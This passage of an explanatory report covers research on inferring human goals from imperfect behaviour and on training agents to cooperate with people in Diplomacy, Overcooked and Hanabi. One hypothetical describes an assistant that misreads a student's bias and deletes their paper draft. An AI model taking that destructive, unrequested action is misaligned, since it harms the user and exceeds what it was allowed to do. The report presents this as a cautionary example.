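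The argument has a gap, because goals and biases may be what actually produces human behaviour, and a description of them could then be the shortest program for the policy, however long it is. One could also invent absurd rivals to the laws of physics, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't show how to tell a goal from its opposite. Those two explanations differ by a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language. Physicists can often tolerate two descriptions that make the same predictions, but an assistant has to choose between a goal and its opposite because they would lead it to do opposite things for the person.

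### The usual assumption

Most methods for inferring goals assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. People make mistakes, but they are more likely to take better actions:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly from then on. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always take the best action. With two actions, a person chooses the better one with probability 0.8, as in the earlier belief-updating example, when $\beta$ times the difference in $Q$ is about 1.39. Because $\beta$ is positive, the formula excludes people who consistently prefer the worse action. This exclusion lets an assistant tell a goal from its opposite.

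RLHF relies on the same formula. A developer observes which of two answers a rater prefers, and assumes that the rater is more likely to prefer an answer the more its reward exceeds the other's. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that standard methods use one fixed $\beta$ for all ratings, and proposes varying $\beta$ so that less reliable judgements count for less.

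Systematic mistakes don't average out the way noise tends to. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, as people often do. A noisy rationality model can't represent this tendency, so it can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. An assistant that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

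More data can make such errors worse. Suppose a person's bias leads them to take the worse of two actions eight times in ten, but the assistant expects this only two times in ten. Each worse action multiplies the odds on the wrong goal by four, and each better one divides them by four. After ten typical actions, the assistant considers the wrong goal 4,096 times as probable as the right one.

### How wrong can the assumption be?

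*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which errors an assistant can tolerate in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. With unlimited data, an assistant that assumes noisy rationality still learns which actions are best if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one, whatever the exact frequencies. To rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, the assistant can be wrong only about the noise parameter $\beta$.

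Other mistakes are more dangerous, such as being slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards or how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the mistake, the error can reach about 0.5. This is a worst case over all reward functions, and typical errors may be much smaller. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in experiments that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors, but that a more accurate model reduces them.

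Hong and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2023. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), they proved that in some settings even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's own measure avoids this problem, so their negative results are harder to dismiss.

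Some ambiguity remains even when people are noisily rational. Someone who presses a lift button may want to reach another floor or just to press the button. An assistant can help equally well under either assumption while the lift works, but if it breaks down, the two goals require different help. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the assistant learned the goal, but can be as harmful as possible in one that works even slightly differently. More varied observation helps with this ambiguity, unlike the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the environments differ enough, what the assistant learns will transfer to new ones even if it can't identify the full reward function.

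Irrational behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, whichever is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an assistant can use this evidence only if it knows the person is optimistic.

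### Learning how people err

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated 12 kinds of people, who walked around a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that gave or took away points. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers assumed each kind of person plans the same way in every grid.

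In one method, the learner saw 7,000 policies together with the goals behind them. It trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the goals that best explained another 1,000 policies. A second method, which had no known goals, first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the inferred goals together. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly for the goals it inferred and measuring how much of the available reward those plans earned.

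| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the biases, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learn the biases with neither known goals nor a starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem in practice. That learner learned almost nothing about what people wanted, even though it predicted their actions fairly well. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 62% for the method that knew some goals.

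Shah and colleagues were cautious about their successful methods because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with a precise planning program, the score for the simulated person who planned perfectly rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. The precise program, which didn't learn biases, did better for all six kinds of simulated people who made no random errors, but worse for five of the six kinds who did. Its overall average was only 71.9%.

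Schwarzer and colleagues train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without the planning network. Its training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. The model achieves nearly the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and also works in simulated robot tasks. Its users must behave in the same way as the people in the training examples, but nobody has to describe how those people behave.

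Both approaches need someone to supply the known goals. Psychologists often do this by paying participants for points and assuming that they want the money. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it comes from the experimenter rather than from the participants' behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) weakens a different assumption, that people already know what they want. The assistant assumes instead that the person will learn their goal over time. The simulated person makes noisy choices based on their current estimate of the reward, and the average error of that estimate shrinks as they learn.

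### Asking, or helping without knowing the goal

An assistant can also look for better evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot identifies aspects of a task that a person seems to have overlooked and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. For example, someone showing it how to carry a cup might have thought about the route but not the cup's angle. The robot assumes that the goal is the same in both sets of demonstrations but uses a separate $\beta$ for each aspect, with a high value for those it asked about.

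Speech and corrections can be even more informative. If people state their goal truthfully 95% of the time, one statement multiplies the odds on the right goal by 19, while two actions that each multiply the odds by four multiply them by 16 in total. The theorem still applies, because speaking is also behaviour. A person may lie, joke or be mistaken, so the assistant has to assume something about how words relate to wishes. But it is probably safer to assume that people usually mean what they say than to rely on most theories of how they plan.

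Often the assistant doesn't need to know the exact goal. An adviser could tell Alice that Bob's hand is probably weaker than hers, and she would call if she wants the money or fold if she wants Bob to win. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) develop a general version of this idea in *AvE*. Their assistant tries to increase a person's control over what happens, without using a list of possible goals. They tested it successfully with people remotely operating a simulated machine.

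This approach still relies on people using their control well. Alice would gain nothing from accurate information if she always acted against her own goals. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also increases the user's influence, and the paper's mathematical analysis assumes the user is noisily rational.

### Where the assumptions can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share some such assumptions. Their theorem doesn't imply that an assistant must get its assumptions from pretraining on human data.

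A programmer can write an assumption about how people's goals shape their behaviour into the assistant, such as the formula for noisy rationality. An assistant can also learn such an assumption in simulation, as the fruit-collecting assistants of Woodward and colleagues did, though those assistants sometimes misread people.

Text is another possible source of assumptions. It contains many accounts of what people wanted, what they did and where they went wrong, which could serve the same purpose as the known goals in the grid experiments. Training on records of actions alone would be less useful, since a model can predict actions well without identifying goals. But text also contains conflicting assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about whether their own choices were rational.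 The case for pretraining therefore depends on whether text provides more accurate assumptions about a particular user than a programmer or a simulation could, which the theorem can't show.

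## Why do agents trained only with each other fail with people?

An agent can know exactly what its partner wants and still be a bad partner. In the example from Strouse and colleagues, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past, but neither can tell from this which side the other will choose. An agent trained through self-play learns only what its own copies choose.

### How self-play settles on a convention

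The table gives the points that both players receive in the corridor.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself in a game where they score one point if both go the same way and nothing otherwise. Its random starting weights happen to make each copy go left with probability 0.51, so going left earns 0.51 points on average and going right earns 0.49. Reinforcement learning makes left a little more likely, which increases the advantage of going left, until both always go left. If the starting probability had been 0.49, both would have learned to always go right.

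Either way, the agent gets a perfect score with its copy. With an agent from a separate training run, it has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, depending on whether that run settled on the same side. Most tasks involve several such choices. If there are five, each between two equally good conventions, two separate runs will agree on all of them only one time in 32. More training doesn't fix this, because the agent already has a perfect score and its partner never goes the other way, so it never learns what to do when someone does.

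Competition between two players works differently. Suppose the numbers in the table are now the agent's gains and the other player's losses. The agent is like a goalkeeper who must dive to the side where a striker shoots. If the goalkeeper dives left slightly more often, a striker who learns has a reason to shoot right, so training against that striker discourages the habit. A goalkeeper who dives each way half the time saves half the shots, whatever the striker does.

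In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. A suitable self-play method can find this strategy without playing against people, and self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker. In the corridor, tossing a coin would also guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner, but two people who share a convention score 1.

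Mistakes by the other player also help the agent in competitive games but hurt it in cooperative ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it counts on its partner to help it get 8 points, but it gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

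### Diplomacy from scratch

Researchers can use the board game Diplomacy to test the same training method with and without a need for cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other. They write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time.

In Diplomacy, a unit can attack a neighbouring area, hold its position or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an army in Marseille that supports an army in Paris as it moves to Burgundy. If the army in Paris does something else, the support is wasted. Players therefore need to agree on who attacks, who supports and where, and several plans are often equally good.

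*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human data. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible actions in a turn, too many to compare. DORA uses one neural network to propose promising actions and another to estimate how well each player will do from a given position. On every turn of a practice game, it considers up to 50 proposed actions for each player and looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, meaning a set of strategies that no player could improve on alone. It also tries small changes to the best actions, in case the proposals missed better ones. It then trains both networks on the results.

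DORA's first test was a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria, where there is nobody to cooperate with. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, practiced as much as they wanted and then played 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 87% overall, or 78% after a correction for luck.

DORA's play was still far from optimal. A program trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of their games. DORA beat the best human players even though von Neumann's guarantee, which requires exactly optimal play, did not hold for it.

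In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each scores one seventh on average, or 14.3%. They compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that searches for good moves using networks trained on human games. They also trained an agent that started from human data and then learned through self-play.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
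|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Agent started from human data | 0.5% |
| Agent started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human data | 2.2% |

The games between the two DORAs are the best evidence for clashing conventions. Both came from the same training method and differed only in their random starting point, so skill is unlikely to explain why each did badly among copies of the other. DORA's 11.0% is less clear, because it could simply mean that DORA plays the seven-player game less well than SearchBot. However, SearchBot should then have done well against six DORAs, and it scored almost nothing.

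Starting from human data helped the agent a great deal against SearchBot, which plays similarly to people. But the benefit faded with more self-play, as the agent's score against SearchBot fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Throughout this training, a frozen network trained on human games proposed the actions. When the proposals could change too, the score after 300,000 updates was only 18.6%.

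Paquette and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent trained on human games. After further training in self-play, it supported other players more often, but the share of this support that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

### Overcooked with real people

Diplomacy players are rivals even when they cooperate, and the seven-player tests above involved only programs. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had already tested self-play agents with people in a fully cooperative game, their simplified version of Overcooked. Each soup takes three onions and earns both cooks 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens:

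- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a shorter route for different parts of the job.
- **Coordination Ring** has a circular path, so the cooks have to avoid meeting head-on.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards cooks who pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

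The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They trained a clone to imitate the players in each set. The first clone was a training partner for their human-aware agent, and the second stood in for a person in simulated tests. In most kitchens, the human-aware agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first clone, because otherwise it tended to let the clone do all the work.

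For comparison, one agent trained in pure self-play and another trained in a group of three agents that practised with each other. Both did extremely well with their usual partners but much worse with the simulated person. The human-aware agent did much better with the simulated person than either of them.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the group-trained agent (*p* < .01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did together.

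The advantage over self-play was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move aside. The researchers left out 41 games, including many in which participants seemed more interested in testing or obstructing the agent than in cooking. With these games included, the advantage was no longer quite significant (*p* = .06).

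In some failures, the agents and people seemed to be following different conventions. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so when a person started filling the other pot, the agent waited.

The waiting agent could also have waited simply because it had never seen a partner use the second pot. Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human-aware agent did better only because the clone behaved more randomly and so exposed it to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because group training, which should also provide variety, hadn't helped.

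Later work suggests that variety matters more than earlier researchers thought. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents for each of the same kitchens and paired them with each other. They then repeated the training, but started the practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so separate agents had no chance to agree on conventions.

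| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

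Varied practice removed much of the difficulty in the three kitchens where self-play agents had trouble working with each other. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions.

They also built a small game that needs no convention. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light one of two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal, and an even-numbered bulb means the other. The second player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because they had learned the meaning of only the bulbs that their usual partner lit. An agent trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone.

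This weakens the case that Overcooked requires human data, but people can create situations that no agent would. In the two kitchens where the self-play agents worked well together, they had all learned much the same habits. Gessler and colleagues note that even in Cramped Room, the agents that Carroll and colleagues published can get stuck when a person leaves plates on several counters.

### A penalty for unlike-human play

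Human data can help with both problems by showing an agent which conventions people use and what situations they create. But a clone, an agent trained to copy people, also learns their mistakes and often plays worse than they do. Training a second agent to do as well as possible with the clone can produce a stronger player, but that agent may exploit quirks of the clone that real people don't share.

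A method called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines imitation with the search for higher reward. It uses a KL penalty like the one in the driving example at the start of the report. Each player $i$ tries to maximise

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected reward when this player follows the policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from people. If $Q(a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$, the best policy has a simple form:

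$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. If the moves are equally good, the agent chooses them exactly as often as people do, however small $\lambda$ is. If B is worth 0.1 points more, the agent chooses it 11% of the time when $\lambda$ is 1, 23% when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and almost always when $\lambda$ is 0.01. A small penalty therefore makes the agent follow people when conventions are equally good, but lets it depart from them when they make mistakes that lose points.

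In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added this penalty to DORA's training method. During training, their agent, Diplodocus, plans for players with a range of $\lambda$ values, which represent how closely each player follows typical human play. When it competes, it mostly uses a very small $\lambda$ for its own moves, so it can play more strongly than the people it plans for.

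Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High had stayed closer to human play in training than Diplodocus-Low. The other two programs were DORA and BRBot, which was trained to get the best results against models that imitate human players. Every program played 50 games, each against six people who didn't know which opponent was the program.

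| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks also account for the strength of opponents and the country each player controlled. DORA, whose method had beaten the best human players at the two-player game, did slightly worse than par. It may have avoided a much worse result because skill at moving one's own units helps even without good cooperation.

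The tournament was too small to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or BRBot. In a larger comparison, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% against a varied group of programs, while BRBot scored 18% and DORA 13%. The best agent that used human data only as a starting point scored 20%, so human data helped more when it constrained the agent throughout training. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

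### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is fully cooperative and depends heavily on conventions. Two players build five coloured sequences of cards numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. They can tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number, but hints are limited, so good players agree on extra meanings for them. Self-play agents invent their own meanings, which a person would be unlikely to guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

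Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, started from about 240,000 online games between people and used the human-like penalty in three steps:

1. They cloned the players, then used search with different penalties to create a human model that covers a range of skill levels.
2. They trained an agent to play well with this model, with a small penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
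3. During real games, the agent looks ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but otherwise stays close to what it learned.

Hu and colleagues trained a baseline agent to get the best results with an ordinary clone. The clone scored 19.7 with itself, but the baseline scored 23.2 with the clone. The researchers suspected the baseline had learned to exploit the clone's flaws.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varied ability each played with a human expert, the baseline and the new agent, with no chance to agree on conventions. They averaged 14.5 points with the expert, 16.7 with the baseline and 17.2 with the new agent. Each average is uncertain by more than a point, and the difference between the two agents was not significant. Expert participants scored 23.1 with another expert but 19.3 with the new agent, probably because the experts already shared well-known conventions.

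In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the baseline, and got a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the baseline. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual .05 level (*p* = .097 for average score and *p* = .058 for perfect scores). Both agents had learned from the same human games, so the experiment compared ways of using human data but didn't test whether an agent needs it.

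### Human language before or after self-play

Language has far more possible conventions than these games. Agents that are free to invent signals have practically no chance of inventing English, so they have to learn it from people at some point. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues asked whether agents should do this before or after self-play in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020).

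They used two games with a speaker and a listener. In one, the speaker used an artificial language to describe an object with six properties, and the listener had to reconstruct the object. In the other, the speaker described a picture in English, and the listener had to pick it out from ten. They wanted listeners that would understand a speaker of each game's language, but they had only a limited number of examples of it. Agents learned better when they studied all the examples before self-play than when they started with self-play.

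Agents trained only with each other fail with people partly because inventing a language is hard. If the speaker's messages mean nothing, the listener does best to ignore them, and then the speaker has no reason to improve them. Even when agents invent a useful language, it usually differs too much from human language to help much.

Correcting one word of an invented language can also leave another word wrong. Suppose self-play has taught an agent to use one word for squares and another for circles, and an example then shows that the "square" word means circle. The agent corrects that word but not the other, so both now mean circle. If the agent sees the example before self-play, it starts with one word for circle and can succeed only by using the other for squares, so self-play teaches it the correct meaning of the second word. Lowe and colleagues saw this pattern in a version of the object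 game with one property and ten words.

In the picture game, however, self-play gradually pulled agents away from English if they had studied the human examples only once. Agents did much better when they kept alternating between self-play and human examples. Each round of self-play usually reduced their understanding of English, but the next round of examples more than restored it. Alternating has much the same purpose as a KL penalty, which also keeps human data influencing the agent while it practises.

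### What later work changed

The main experiments above date from 2019 to 2022, and their agents learned a single game from data about that game. Lowe and colleagues explicitly left out pretraining on large collections of text. Other researchers have since tried to prevent arbitrary conventions without human data, with mixed success.

Gessler and colleagues found that the old kitchens mostly tested an agent's ability to handle unfamiliar situations, so they designed new ones in which cooks have to share information, such as a recipe that only one of them can see. In some kitchens, the cooks have to work out how to communicate during the game. Varied practice is no longer enough in these kitchens. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues compared the earlier results on six of these layouts with those of language models that write a policy as code and improve it by testing it in self-play. The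 scores below are averages over the six layouts.

| Method | With itself | With an agent from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 164 | 12 |
| Code written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Self-play gave no richer feedback than before, but the agents interpreting it had been pretrained on human text and told to work well with unfamiliar partners. They often wrote policies that adapt to what the partner does. Two runs of the same language model may agree partly because they share habits, but policies written by models from different companies also worked well together. GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six layouts, so it probably hadn't just memorised solutions.

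Chirra and colleagues gave language models a written description of human players' conventions in Hanabi and had them write policies for the game. These policies did worse with copies of themselves than the best self-play agents did. The researchers then trained new agents in self-play while encouraging them to favour the moves these policies would choose. The new agents did about as well with each other as the best earlier agents, and better than any of them with bots that imitate human players. The method is similar to piKL, but the human conventions came from a written guide and a pretrained model instead of hundreds of thousands of recorded games.

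## Can agents cooperate with people without human data?

An agent trained without human data can't learn which conventions people use, but its designers can keep it from depending on any single one. They have tried giving it many different partners, discouraging arbitrary choices, changing how it interprets its partner's moves, and training it in many environments. In all the games below, the agent trains on the game's score, which gives it the goal but no information about how people behave.

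### Practising with many partners

Strouse and colleagues call their method Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. They train 32 agents separately in self-play and save three versions of each: the agent with its random starting weights, a half-trained version that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent.
2. They freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

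Agents from separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and the saved versions differ in skill. Because these partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Training with unskilled partners made the agent much better at cooperating. In simulated games of Overcooked, the new agent and a model that imitated human players delivered 10.6 soups per game. When a version trained only with fully trained partners took the new agent's place, the pair delivered 4.7. With a partner that still had its random starting weights, the new agent's pair delivered 8.6 soups per game, compared with 1.0 for the other version's pair.

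In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with a clone of human players (*p* < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (*p* = .047). People delivered about as many soups with the group-trained agent as with the clone-trained one but preferred the clone-trained one (*p* = .003), so their preferences didn't depend on scores alone.

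The agents' behaviour helps explain these results. People and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. People also stood still far more than self-play agents did. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had probably learned to cope with this by training with unskilled partners.

Human data did play a small part in the design. Strouse and colleagues chose the number of training partners by testing agents trained with different numbers of them alongside a model trained to imitate human players. They found little improvement beyond 32 partners, but warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number.

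### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Other-play discourages the agent from adopting some conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random from the nine 1-point levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both pick the 0.9-point lever, they always get 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, because an agent and its copy can always agree on which.

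A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. Other-play looks for the policy that scores best when a random symmetry relabels the partner's side of the game:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected score, $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after relabelling. If the agent always picks the third lever, relabelling may send its partner to any of the nine equivalent levers, and the average score falls to 0.11. No other lever is equivalent to the 0.9 lever, so relabelling never moves it.

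This works only if some option stands out. In the corridor, left and right are equivalent and there is no third option, so other-play does no better than tossing a coin. People often share an arbitrary convention in such cases. For example, drivers in any one country keep to the same side of the road, but an agent couldn't work out which side from the rules of driving alone.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player in every practice game. The agent then can't learn that a red hint means "play your newest card", because its partner may see the red cards as blue. Without other-play, agents averaged 24.0 points with themselves but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the average with separately trained agents to 15.3. Training the agents to predict which cards were safe to play raised it to 17.7 without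 other-play and 22.1 with it. The agents' scores with themselves hardly changed.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.8 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.2 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Each agent played each of the 20 decks once, with one person, and the other-play agent did better on 15 decks and worse on three (*p* = .004).

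Other-play doesn't prevent every private code. An agent can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", as one of the trained agents did, because this code treats all the colours alike.

### Taking moves at face value

Off-belief learning is designed to prevent these codes too. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 0.5. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing any points, end the game to earn 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal.

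Self-play agents use the lamp as a code and score 10 with their own copies. But training runs split about evenly between two opposite codes, so agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5, whichever run their partner comes from.

They learn to do this because training has them assume that everyone chose their past moves at random but will play well from now on. The value of a situation to a player is then

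$$V(h) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

Here $h$ is what the player has seen so far, and $\tau$ is a possible full history of the game, including what the player couldn't see. $P(\tau \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of $\tau$ if everyone had followed the random policy $\pi_0$. $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected score if everyone follows the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on.

A random player would use the lamp the same way for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the lamp and his best move is to decline. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the animal, whatever her reasons for removing it. Alice therefore expects 0.5 points from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier. If she assumed that Bob would also act randomly in the future, showing him the animal would be pointless and she would end the game.

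Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure leads to a single policy, so separate runs should learn the same one. In Hanabi, an agent trained this way takes a green hint to mean only that the card is green. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the facts well.

The researchers can then repeat the procedure, replacing the random policy with the one they just trained. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Repeating the procedure brings back some conventions, but every training run should derive them in the same way.

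| Hanabi agent | With itself | With agents from separate runs | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The level-1 agent scored nearly 21 of 25 points without conventions, which means much of the skill in Hanabi doesn't depend on them. The researchers tested these agents with a clone rather than with people. They also point out that people adapt to each other and invent conventions during a game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture. The proof that off-belief learning leads to a single policy applies only when players take turns. If two people choose a side of the corridor at the same time, neither has a past move to interpret, so off-belief learning is no different from self-play.

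### Practising in many kitchens

Cross-Environment Cooperation goes back to ordinary self-play but varies the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, wrote a program that creates new Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters around them, and makes sure the players can reach at least one of each. Sometimes it rotates the kitchen. It can produce about $10^{17}$ different kitchens.

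An agent that always works in the same kitchen can learn a fixed sequence of moves, such as walking clockwise and stopping at the third counter. This sequence may not work in a new kitchen, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as going to the nearest free pot and staying out of its partner's way.

Jha and colleagues trained agents for three billion steps, leaving out the five standard kitchens. Eighty people then played with these agents and with others, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The new agents scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did (*p* < .001), but lower than agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner makes some random moves. Unlike Jha and colleagues' agents, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens.

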